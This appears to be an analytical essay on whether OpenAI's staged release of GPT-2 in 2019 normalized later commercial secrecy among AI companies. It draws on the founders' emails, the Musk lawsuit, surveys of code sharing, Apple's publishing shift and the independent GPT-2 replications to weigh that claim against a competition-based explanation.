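# Did the staged release of GPT-2 normalize later commercial secrecy in AI?

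## The claim, the rival explanation and how to test them

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. The AI laboratory OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a small version, saying that people could misuse the larger ones, and did not release the full model until November. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that OpenAI and much of the industry kept their models and training methods private from OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, onward. Some observers think the staged release of GPT-2 gave AI companies an accepted safety reason for secrecy that also protected their business. Without it, they argue, the companies would have had to defend the secrecy as commercial. Others answer that competition, especially after OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, would have made the companies secretive anyway.

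### What researchers expected to see in 2019

An AI research project in 2019 usually ended in a paper of about eight pages for one of the field's large conferences. Colleagues also expected researchers to share their code. Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the field, describes an informal custom of uploading code to public sites such as GitHub, often along with the trained model. Sharing a model means sharing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the developer's help.

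The custom had scientific reasons behind it. Code lets others repeat an experiment, and weights let them check that a model performs as its makers report. Rebuilding a large model from code alone could take many weeks and thousands of dollars, so as models grew, the weights became the part of a publication that outsiders needed most. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) adds that openness spreads the benefits of research and lets researchers build on one another's work. Researchers felt strongly enough about openness to protest against the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* for putting its papers behind a paywall.

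In practice, AI researchers did not follow the principle of openness strictly. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few groups always published a system that others could run, and that groups often left things out for practical or commercial reasons. Researchers at Google and Facebook used in-house datasets that they did not share. OpenAI gave a new reason for holding back GPT-2, which was risk. Shevlane knows of no attempt before 2019 to make risk a factor in how AI researchers share their work. Clark directed policy at OpenAI in 2019, and his retrospective, *Import AI 375* (2024), describes the standard process as publishing a paper, releasing the code and releasing the model. It calls the handling of GPT-2 an experiment.

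### Terms

In an open release, the developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, usually with code and a paper. In a staged release, the developer publishes smaller or weaker versions first and larger ones later, while watching for misuse. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives GPT-2 as an example because OpenAI released it in four sizes over nine months and studied possible harms between releases. Under hosted access, people use a model on the developer's computers through an app or an API (a programming interface), without receiving the weights.

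GPT-2's staged release ended with the full model being public, whereas a developer can offer hosted access indefinitely without releasing the weights. If later companies borrowed anything from GPT-2 to justify never releasing their weights, it was more likely the concern about misuse than the practice of releasing in stages.

Withholding means not sharing something that researchers would expect to see, such as weights, methods, papers or the model itself. These differ so much in their effects that each use of the word should specify what was withheld. A safety justification is a stated reason for withholding that cites harm the released work could do. For example, OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) cites fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media as the grounds for holding back the larger versions. A commercial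 justification cites competition, revenue or cost. Both terms describe a company's stated reasons, which may differ from its actual motives.

### The normalization claim

The normalization claim is that GPT-2's staged release made safety an acceptable reason for secrecy, and that this changed what companies later withheld for commercial gain, or when or how they withheld it. The claim has five steps.

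1. Departing from openness needed a reason.
2. GPT-2 made possible harm an accepted reason.
3. Companies later gave that reason for withholding that also served their business.
4. Without it, they would have had to give commercial reasons.
5. Those commercial reasons would have cost them enough (in staff, reputation or political goodwill) to change what they withheld, when they did so or how.

The reception of GPT-2 supports the starting point. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, a critical 2019 essay in The Gradient, treated OpenAI's publication of impressive results as unsurprising and its deliberate decision not to publish in full as what called for argument. Clark recalls that people saw the decision as odd marketing, a breach of academic norms or youthful naivety.

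That same hostility makes it harder to show that possible harm became an accepted reason for withholding models. If many researchers rejected that reason in 2019, it must have become accepted later, or by a different audience, such as policymakers.

Whether giving commercial reasons would have hurt companies more is harder still to establish, because it depends on what would have happened if they had had no safety justification to give. The loose publication practices of 2019 count against the claim. If Google could keep a dataset to itself without citing any danger, perhaps giving a commercial reason would have done a company little harm. A defender of the claim can reply that withholding the model a paper describes raises more questions than withholding a dataset, which few people notice.

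### The market explanation

The market explanation is the view that competition, especially after ChatGPT, would have produced the same secrecy without GPT-2 or any claim that a text generator was dangerous. A company that sells hosted access to a model loses sales if customers can run the model themselves, and publishing its methods helps rivals catch up. Both losses grow with the cost of training and the size of the market. Openness brought AI laboratories prestige and recruits, and it lost them little revenue while they had few paying customers. Once they had more customers, openness meant giving away the product they were selling.

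If the rival explanation is right, companies should become more secretive after market events, such as a product launch, a rival's advance or a large investment. A company that openly cites competition should lose no more staff or standing than one that cites harm. Companies that rejected the safety justification should also become secretive once they have enough to protect, even if they made their name with open releases. A company that became secretive early, with no product to defend and for reasons it took from GPT-2, would count against this explanation. So would a commercial justification that provoked a damaging revolt.

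Two of these tests are weaker than they look. Timing is weak evidence for the years just after GPT-2 because OpenAI became more commercial at the same time. In 2019 it set up a profit-making arm and took a billion dollars from Microsoft, according to the summary on Pedro Doria's wiki of *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao's 2025 book about OpenAI. Either GPT-2 or these commercial changes could therefore explain a decision made in 2020. The ease of giving a commercial reason is also weak evidence, because a reason that people readily accepted in 2023 might not have been accepted in 2020. By 2023, several years of closed models, some of them closed on safety grounds, may have accustomed people to secrecy. If so, they accepted the commercial reason partly because of GPT-2.

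### Two sufficient causes

Suppose a restaurant has always given its recipes to anyone who asks. In March a customer falls ill after cooking one of them badly, and the owner stops sharing them for safety reasons. In September a rival opens across the street, which would have made the owner stop anyway. Without the illness, the recipes would still have been secret by Christmas, but the owner would have shared them for six more months, might then have withheld only the best sellers, and would have had to tell the regulars that the reason was money.

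Philosophers call this kind of situation overdetermination. The usual way to test a cause is to imagine it absent and ask whether the outcome would still have happened. This test fails when a second cause would have produced the same outcome, but it works again if the outcome is defined specifically enough that the second cause would not have produced it.

The market explanation may well be right that the large laboratories would eventually have become secretive anyway. The normalization claim requires only that the staged release of GPT-2 affected when they did so, what form the secrecy took, or how much it hurt them through resignations, harder recruiting, bad press and suspicious legislators. A company that withholds a method a year before competition would have forced it to gains a year's lead, and a company that can cite danger may face less resistance than one that cites revenue. Proof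 that every large laboratory would have been closed by 2026 therefore does not refute the claim.

The claim also doesn't require anyone to have lied, because a sincere reason can still serve the business. Shevlane describes the API for GPT-3 as both an attempt to make money and a chance to try out rules and monitoring that an open release would have made impossible. Lawfare credited OpenAI with fostering public debate over GPT-2 but warned that closed publication systematically favors larger research institutions over smaller ones. Large institutions gain that advantage whatever their motives. The normalization claim could therefore be true even if a company's staff truly feared misuse, and evidence that the company profited does not show that the fear was a pretext.

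### Who has argued each side

The idea that GPT-2 might set a precedent dates from its release. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quoted Chip Huyen, then a deep learning engineer at Nvidia, who doubted that a staged release had achieved much for a model that others could easily replicate. Huyen thought it might still be useful because it "sets a precedent for future projects" and people would come to see staged release as an option. The remark was mildly approving and did not concern commerce. OpenAI wanted a precedent too. Clark told the magazine that the field would need a huge number of historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating them.

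Whittlestone and Ovadya raised the commercial worry in the same year. They called for institutions to govern decisions about publication, so that laboratories "cannot use misuse as an excuse for simply keeping research advances to themselves." They were describing a future danger and expressly declined to judge GPT-2.

Hao's work gives some support to both the claim and the rival explanation. According to the wiki, the book treats the withholding of GPT-2 as both principled and performative, and argues that talk of safety helped OpenAI build authority, especially with policymakers who liked to see someone in the industry take danger seriously. Of the published sources, it comes closest to explaining how the safety justification gained acceptance after researchers had scorned it. But the same summary says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for publishing less as part of a plan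 to stay ahead, and that transparency norms were already weakening before ChatGPT and collapsed further after it.

*Cracking the 'Empire of AI'*, Brodsky's interview with Hao for IBM, supports the same conclusion. It dates OpenAI's turn from openness to early 2019, when GPT-2 was announced, but attributes the secrecy that followed to competition. OpenAI argued that disclosing too much would give away its advantage. The article also cites a cause outside both explanations, that training datasets had grown too large for anyone to document properly.

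In *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, Hao writes that nothing about the present form of AI was inevitable and that it came out of "thousands of subjective choices" by people with power. However, she is writing there about generative AI as a whole and does not single out the GPT-2 decision as one of the choices that mattered.

The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, a 2026 article, comes closest to a verdict. It credits GPT-2 with setting the precedent that laboratories need not release everything, but holds that the industry then abandoned the precedent and released models with added safeguards, until the AI company Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public. This conclusion depends heavily on what counts as a release. The Decoder counts GPT-3's API as one, although OpenAI gave users hosted access and withheld the weights. If release means publishing the weights, GPT-3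 continued the precedent set by GPT-2.

Clark now suspects that withholding GPT-2 had the opposite effect, provoking other groups into building and publishing similar models, and that a plain open release would have led to fewer replications. Such a backlash would weaken the normalization claim without supporting the market explanation. But it concerns the first replications, and companies could still have found the reason for withholding GPT-2 useful some years later, even if it irritated researchers in 2019. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) attributes a more modest influence to the episode, saying that it drew attention to the link between release and misuse, after which developers adopted a variety of release strategies.

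Nobody appears to have published the full counterfactual argument, which would run from GPT-2 through the safety justification to a world in which companies had to cite commercial interest and behaved differently as a result. The published pieces cover the precedent, the fear of abuse and the growth of OpenAI's authority, but not what a company would have lost by giving a commercial justification in, say, 2020.

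### Four questions for every case

The cases that can distinguish between the two views date from 2016, before GPT-2 existed, to 2026. The same questions apply to each.

1. What did the company withhold: weights, methods, papers or the model itself?
2. What reason did it give at the time, as opposed to years afterward?
3. What did it stand to gain, given its products, rivals and investors at that date?
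4. Does any evidence trace the decision to GPT-2? A statement by the people who made the decision is the best evidence, followed by a policy or a group of staff that carried over from OpenAI. A mere resemblance between two safety justifications is weak evidence, because a company worried about misuse could have arrived at the same words alone.

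## Before GPT-2: secrecy and plans for secrecy, 2016 to 2018

Three years before OpenAI withheld GPT-2, its founders were already planning to eventually share less of their research, citing safety. Their emails, which became public through a lawsuit, also show that they valued openness partly because it helped them hire. Elsewhere, most AI researchers published papers without code, and no publisher required them to explain why. Apple, which had kept its AI research to itself, began publishing in 2016 to attract researchers.

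### The emails of January 2016

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and its founders praised open-source AI in interviews. In private they had already allowed for exceptions. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation, includes a November 2015 message from Sam Altman to his co-founder Elon Musk. Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the laboratory released any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity."

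On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, who led Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, emailed Musk to object to the interviews. Hassabis wrote that open-sourcing AI was no panacea for the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. The compilation hides the sender's name, but *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, which reprints documents from public records, identifies Hassabis.

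Musk forwarded the message to Altman and two other co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman. Sutskever replied within the hour and conceded much of the objection. He argued that publishing everything would be dangerous if there was a "hard takeoff", in which AI passes very quickly from ordinary to far greater than human ability, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. An unscrupulous person with enough hardware could then use the published work to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, Sutskever wrote, "but it's totally OK to not share the science." He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for recruitment in the short and possibly medium term. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

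Sutskever argued that OpenAI should stay open for now to help with hiring and close later because of the danger. He did not mention revenue or rivals, and OpenAI had no product to protect, so the exchange is poor evidence that the founders were preparing a safety excuse for commercial secrecy. It is better evidence that their openness was partly a recruiting tool. A month earlier, Musk had told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent.

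The harm Sutskever feared, a superhuman system in the wrong hands, was also much larger than the misuse OpenAI later cited for GPT-2. Someone who agreed with all of his message could still have published GPT-2 in full, reasoning that a text generator was nowhere near a hard takeoff.

The head of DeepMind, OpenAI's main rival, was also making this argument in January 2016, so any later caution at DeepMind may have an origin older than GPT-2.

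### Competition, money and the Charter

Brockman was soon ready to state the plan publicly. In March 2016 a fact-checker at Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman drafted a reply saying that doing so was the best approach in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology." Musk approved the wording.

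A competitive argument against openness appeared in the founders' emails in January 2018. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company Tesla, wrote to Musk that OpenAI was burning cash and could not match Google's scale. He argued that Google could copy any published advance almost immediately and run it on far more computers, so a laboratory that could not compete but worked openly might be helping Google "for free". Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman and said it was exactly right.

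Karpathy gave the core of the market explanation a year before GPT-2 and almost five years before ChatGPT. However, he proposed Tesla's money as the remedy, and Musk's endorsement also focused on Tesla. Brockman took a different view of openness that evening, telling Musk that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground" and that to keep it, the laboratory should be seen as one that "keeps the other actors honest and open via leading by example."

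By then the founders had spent months discussing whether to become a business. Brockman's private notes from 2017, which OpenAI published at greater length in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), describe a September call in which Musk wanted to move from a nonprofit to some kind of company without losing the moral high ground. On 6 November, after a breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company committed to a public purpose. He also worried that telling Musk they were committed to the nonprofit would have been "a lie" if they turned it into a company three months later.

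The published extracts concern control, structure and money. They do not mention publishing, so they cannot show that the founders meant to use safety as a cover. They do show that Brockman and Sutskever wanted a profit-making company more than a year before GPT-2, although OpenAI did not create one until March 2019. OpenAI could therefore have had a commercial motive for withholding GPT-2 while it was still a nonprofit with nothing to sell.

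OpenAI made its expectation of secrecy public in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles. It was publishing most of its AI research at the time, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The draft that Altman sent Musk on 2 April 2018, a week before the planned release, contains the same sentence about publishing as the version on OpenAI's website. Musk replied that the draft sounded fine.

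OpenAI gave no competitive reason in that sentence. The emails give little support to the suspicion that it was restating Karpathy's argument in more respectable terms. The dates allow it, but Sutskever's safety argument is two years older than Karpathy's email. "Security" may also refer to theft by foreign governments. In July 2017 Musk had sent Brockman and Sutskever a news story about China's plans for AI, warning, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and Brockman agreed completely. By 2018 the founders had heard safety, security and competition given as reasons to be less open, and they published the first two. Sutskever publicly gave competition as a reason in 2023, in an interview about GPT-4.

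### How the documents came out, and what the trial decided

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in early 2024, alleging that they had abandoned the laboratory's original mission. OpenAI (2024) responded by publishing some of his emails, including the January 2016 exchange, to show that he had accepted a less open laboratory. In the main text of its post, OpenAI ended the Sutskever quotation at "share the science", just before the remark about recruitment. Metz and Ghaffary (2024) made the same omission in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*. Readers of the shortened quotation saw a principled argument about safety but not the admission that openness also served OpenAI's interests.

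More emails became public as court exhibits. Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's notes through legal discovery and quoted short passages in a filing. In January 2026, OpenAI published longer extracts, saying the quoted passages were misleading without context.

Both sides chose documents to win an argument about money and control, and parts of the emails remain blacked out. There could be a franker discussion of commercial secrecy that neither side had a reason to publish. But the founders' emails are better evidence of what they thought in 2016 than their later statements, because they did not yet have a decision to defend when they wrote the emails.

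The trial settled nothing about openness. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury in Oakland, California, took about two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely. According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, so they did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding purpose. Musk said he would appeal.

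KTVU's *Live updates*, a local television station's notes from the courtroom, paraphrase OpenAI's lawyer as saying in closing arguments that the company had removed the words "open source" from its founding certificate to avoid speeding up its competitors. If the paraphrase is accurate, OpenAI was willing in 2026 to give a jury a plainly commercial reason for secrecy. That does not show that it would have been as comfortable giving one in 2019.

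### How often papers came with code

In ordinary AI research during the 2010s, researchers often needed no reason to depart from openness, although the normalization claim is based on the assumption that they did. *Artificial intelligence faces reproducibility crisis*, Matthew Hutson's 2018 article in *Science*, named unpublished code as one of the obstacles to reproducing key results.

The best figures come from *State of the Art* (Gundersen and Kjensmo, 2018), which examined 400 papers from AAAI and IJCAI, two large AI conferences, held between 2013 and 2016. Of these, 325 reported experiments. In a slightly revised version of the survey's data, 8 percent of those 325 papers came with code for the AI method, 6 percent with code for running the experiment, and 56 percent with training data. Companies were not the main reason so few papers shared code. Only 9 percent of purely academic papers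 came with code for the method, compared with 5 percent of papers with authors from outside academia, and the difference could be due to chance. Gundersen and Kjensmo note that publishers did not require authors to share code or data.

These rates do not fit well with the custom of sharing that Shevlane describes. This is probably partly because the survey ends in 2016 and covers the whole range of AI, including many small academic projects, while GPT-2 came from a prominent laboratory in 2019. Habits were also changing, since papers from 2016 documented their experiments somewhat better than papers from 2013 and 2014, so the survey cannot establish the rate just before GPT-2.

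It does show that an author could leave out code with little penalty. OpenAI could have published its GPT-2 paper and the small model without mentioning the larger ones, just as hundreds of other authors had said nothing about their code. Some people would have complained, given the laboratory's name and the attention its results attracted. The assumption holds better in a narrower form, that a well-known laboratory needed a reason once it announced that it was withholding something.

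### Why Apple began to publish

Apple was the large technology company best known for secrecy about AI. According to Business Insider's *Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research*, it regarded its research as valuable intellectual property, which gave it a commercial reason to withhold papers as well as code. Richard Zemel, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Bloomberg in 2015 that Apple was "off the scale in terms of secrecy", a remark that Cult of Mac repeated in 2016.

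Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, told Business Insider that scientists build their careers on intellectual influence, so a company that forbids them to discuss their work will "basically ruin their career." Facebook's laboratory required its researchers to publish.

Apple's secrecy may have made it harder to hire researchers. In February 2016 Brockman emailed Musk that Apple was "a bit desperate" and was offering researchers $550,000 a year in cash, but that he did not think anyone good was accepting. *OpenAI Email Archives* shows that OpenAI was then offering new recruits a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000. Brockman was a rival recruiter, however, and did not say that secrecy was Apple's problem. Facebook was also offering some people more than Apple was, so pay may explain part of the difficulty.

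Apple began to relax its secrecy about AI research in 2016 to attract and keep talented staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016). That October it hired Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, to direct its AI research. In December he showed a conference audience a slide that read "Can we publish? Yes", according to domain-b's *Apple to start publishing its AI research* (2016). Apple's first paper, on training programs with simulated images, appeared within weeks, and in July 2017 the company opened a website for its research.

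Apple's reversal is evidence that commercial secrecy could hurt a company before 2019, and the normalization claim depends on this. But the evidence is about withholding papers. Researchers who are allowed to publish get credit for their work even if the company keeps the weights, and OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2. Apple's case therefore applies more directly to later decisions to withhold methods and papers.

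LeCun's argument also applies whatever the reason for secrecy, since a researcher who cannot publish loses the same credit whether the employer cites danger or profit. A safety justification would make secrecy less of an obstacle to hiring only if researchers were willing to give up some credit for a cause they believed in. OpenAI's founders did recruit by appealing to such a cause. When they heard in December 2015 that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to their staff, Altman told Musk that the team felt great, because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. A laboratory that hires this way has more to lose than Apple did by citing revenue as its reason for secrecy, and more to gain by citing safety.

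### What was left for GPT-2 to change

Documents from 2015 to 2018 show that OpenAI had a safety justification for secrecy before GPT-2. Its founders had the argument by January 2016 and published a forecast based on it in April 2018. This rules out the simplest version of the normalization claim, that OpenAI discovered the justification through GPT-2. Without GPT-2, OpenAI would probably have cited safety as a reason to withhold a later, more capable model. In OpenAI's own conduct, GPT-2 probably changed at most how early the company began to withhold models and how small a danger it considered sufficient reason to do so.

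Other companies could not have learned from the emails, which stayed private until 2024. They could read the Charter, but in it OpenAI only predicted that it would publish less, without naming a model or a harm. GPT-2 was the first prominent example they could follow, and it let them see how researchers, journalists and policymakers would react.

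## GPT-2 in 2019: what OpenAI withheld and why

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, ten months after it had predicted in its Charter that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. The announcement blog post, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), quoted that prediction and suggested that it might be starting to come true with GPT-2.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the text of eight million web pages, and the model could continue a prompt in coherent prose for a page or more. When OpenAI's researchers gave it two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a news story with a biologist from the University of La Paz. OpenAI admitted that a good sample usually took a few tries and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

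### What OpenAI released, and when

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes. In February 2019 it published only the smallest model, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the weights of the three larger models, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI released the larger models over the next nine months, while it was also becoming a business.

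| 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI's business |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters, paper, code for generating text | Nonprofit laboratory |
| March | | Creates a capped-profit company |
| May | 355 million parameters, sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text | |
| July | | Microsoft invests $1 billion |
| 20 August | 774 million parameters, first version of the report on release strategies | |
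| 5 November | 1.5 billion parameters | |

OpenAI did not announce this sequence in advance. In February it said it was not releasing the trained model and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May. It also became more open with the weights than with the data. The timeline in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* lists only a portion of the training text among the releases.

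From May, OpenAI shared the two largest models with selected outsiders, and by August it had four research partners. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-generated disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon looked for biases in the model's output, and the University of Texas at Austin tried to detect text the model had generated.

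OpenAI's standard contract allowed a partner to use the model only for approved research. The partner could not share the model or use it commercially, had to report every four weeks, and had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Some partners received a secure interface for generating text instead of the model, which was a small, early form of hosted access.

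### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI attributed the decision to "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news and spam.

OpenAI called its decision not to release the full GPT-2 model an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". The phrase "too dangerous to release" is often attributed to OpenAI, but it does not appear in the announcement. The Gradient used it in 2019 to describe the media coverage.

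OpenAI also argued that AI researchers would eventually need rules about what to publish, as researchers in biotechnology and computer security already did. This argument did not require GPT-2 itself to be dangerous. A senior staff member whom Shevlane calls Cameron said that OpenAI withheld the model partly because of misuse and partly as "a symbolic thing". Cameron thought that new publication norms would seem like a joke in 2019 but would be very important within five years, so the field had to start early.

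Worries about misuse began before the announcement. OpenAI's staff tried out the model during 2018, and some compared it to a text version of deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos. Cameron remembered people advising against a release before the American midterm elections that November.

Google also influenced the timing. In January 2019 its researchers published a blog post about a related model and mentioned that it might generate realistic, long articles. Cameron expected Google to play down the risks and recalled thinking, "We should try and frame this." Here OpenAI was competing with Google for influence over the debate rather than for revenue.

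Shevlane interviewed OpenAI's staff after the decision had drawn heavy criticism, so they had reason to present it as principled. But the remark about symbolism is not especially flattering, because it amounts to admitting part of what the critics suspected, that the danger of this particular model did not fully explain the decision.

### How staged release worked

OpenAI planned to use what it learned from each version of GPT-2 to decide when to publish the next. Meanwhile, researchers could build tools for detecting machine-written text, and the public could get used to such text existing. OpenAI hoped to learn about the model's effects sooner while slowing its spread. Shevlane describes this method as an attempt to escape a dilemma identified by the scholar David Collingridge, which is that people find out what a technology does to society only after it has spread too far to reverse.

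Staged release works only while nobody else publishes an equivalent model. OpenAI conceded in February that some researchers could reproduce its results. It claimed only that withholding the model would initially limit how many organizations did so and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

In April, one of Cameron's colleagues pointed out that OpenAI was nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions about release. By November it had more, including a study in which Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. OpenAI reported average scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. The small difference between the two largest models made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model.

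Other findings were less reassuring. The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts and found that it could then write propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's detector recognized about 95 percent of the largest model's output, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate.

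OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums where people organize disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code and no clear cases of misuse. It believed this talk was a result of the media attention that followed its announcement. It could not observe sophisticated criminals or state agencies, but it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

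The lack of visible misuse could mean that the delay prevented harm or that the model posed little danger. A model with almost the same credibility score had been public since August, and OpenAI had seen no misuse of it. This makes it more likely that GPT-2 was of little use to ordinary spammers, but it doesn't show what a government could have done with it.

### The criticisms

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, described the first reactions a day after the announcement in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He reported that academics who work on language had responded mostly with hostility, claiming that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype. OpenAI had briefed a handful of journalists beforehand, and some researchers complained that reporters had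 been able to try the model before scientists could.

Shevlane offers a good explanation for this suspicion. A laboratory can hardly warn that its model has a new and dangerous ability without also claiming credit for something new. Academics already resented how effectively companies marketed their own papers, and many took the warning as more marketing. One mocked OpenAI by pointing out that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard test by only 0.8 points. Shevlane thinks GPT-2's methods were familiar but the quality of its text was new.

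Among academics in 2019, then, the safety justification attracted charges of self-interest instead of protecting OpenAI from them.

A second group of critics argued that OpenAI was holding back research on defenses. Rowan Zellers, the lead author of Grover, a similar model that writes fake news, told Shevlane that withholding GPT-2 was the biggest danger, because researchers who could not study it would have no defense when attackers built something better. OpenAI replied in *Release Strategies* that publishing a model also enables misuse and that defenses can fail. It tried to help outside researchers by publishing about 250,000 samples of text for each model and setting and forming the four partnerships.

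The partnerships were too few to satisfy the critics. Zellers recalled that OpenAI offered his group only a demonstration of one of the smaller withheld models. This was not enough for the research they planned, so they built their own model.

OpenAI also had outside defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to the magazine's earlier critical essay, questioned the nearly universal assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

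The most practical objection was that others would soon copy the model anyway. An assistant professor at New York University told a reporter that one person with enough computing power could do it in a month or two. Students in Germany and the United States tried to copy it that summer.

### Connor Leahy changes his mind

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google had supplied most of the computing power free through a research program, and Leahy later put its value at about $43,000. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

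Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, and some of the GPT-2 researchers talked to Leahy by video call. Clark explained how people might misuse the model, citing Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea as an example. Afterward, Leahy took the risks more seriously but still leaned toward publishing.

Leahy then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. The researcher told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that it was important that OpenAI was trying to establish a habit of caution before anyone built more dangerous systems. Leahy agreed at once and decided not to publish. He told Shevlane that the existing norm was "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and that he did not want to become famous as the first person to break a better one.

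Leahy's model was much weaker than OpenAI's. In a follow-up post, *Addendum*, he reported an error score of 43.79 on text from Wikipedia, where GPT-2 scored 18.67, and 109.47 on another test, where GPT-2 scored 8.63. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as OpenAI's smallest one, but he withheld it because publishing it would have undermined his message.

Leahy's decision to withhold his model is good evidence that GPT-2 influenced someone as a precedent, because he did it to preserve the norm even though OpenAI's case about misuse had not convinced him. But he was one student with no business to protect, and he already admired the institute whose researcher persuaded him.

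### OpenGPT-2

On 20 August, OpenAI wrote that coordination was "difficult, but possible". It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Two master's students at Brown University released one two days later.

In *OpenGPT-2* (2019), Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues stressed that the students on the project had no previous experience with language models. They adapted the code that Zellers's group had published for Grover and collected their own training text following OpenAI's description. According to Shevlane, their model generally predicted text slightly less well than the full GPT-2 but better than the 774-million-parameter version. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that many other people could do the same, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text.

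The students valued the computing power for one training run at about $50,000, and Google again provided it free. The whole project used about $500,000 worth because they trained ten models with different settings, and the first turned out to be the best. Aaron Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month could probably have trained such a model for under $10,000, which he thought made GPT-2 a poor candidate for staged release. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy's estimate that training a model that beats GPT-2 on a broad set of tests now costs about $73 and takes three hours.

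OpenAI's decision helped prompt both projects. The Brown students had originally wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get access to it or reach the paper's authors. Leahy told Shevlane that the mystery around the model had made copying it more attractive. Both accounts support Clark's later suspicion that withholding GPT-2 encouraged people to replicate it.

Google had a commercial reason to help the students replicate GPT-2. Gokaslan explained that for a time it was much easier to train models like GPT-2 on Google's chips than on anyone else's, so every published replication advertised them. Google also asked the students to release their model quietly, to avoid headlines about handing out dangerous computing power. Commercial pressure in 2019 could therefore favor openness. The market explanation describes a pressure toward secrecy on companies that sell access to their own models, which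 OpenAI did not start doing until 2020.

### Why OpenAI finished the release

By November the delay was protecting very little, because the software company Salesforce had published a slightly larger model, with its weights, in September. OpenAI acknowledged that larger models were available and said it had kept to its plan to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". Cameron told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision.

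It is therefore hard to know how long OpenAI would have waited if nobody had caught up. In August it expected to publish the full model within a few months, but warned that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model could change that.

### Was the withholding commercial?

OpenAI created its capped-profit company less than a month after announcing GPT-2. Investors in the new company could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, which kept control. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. Brockman and Sutskever had wanted a for-profit company in 2017, so OpenAI's leaders probably had investors in mind when they announced GPT-2.

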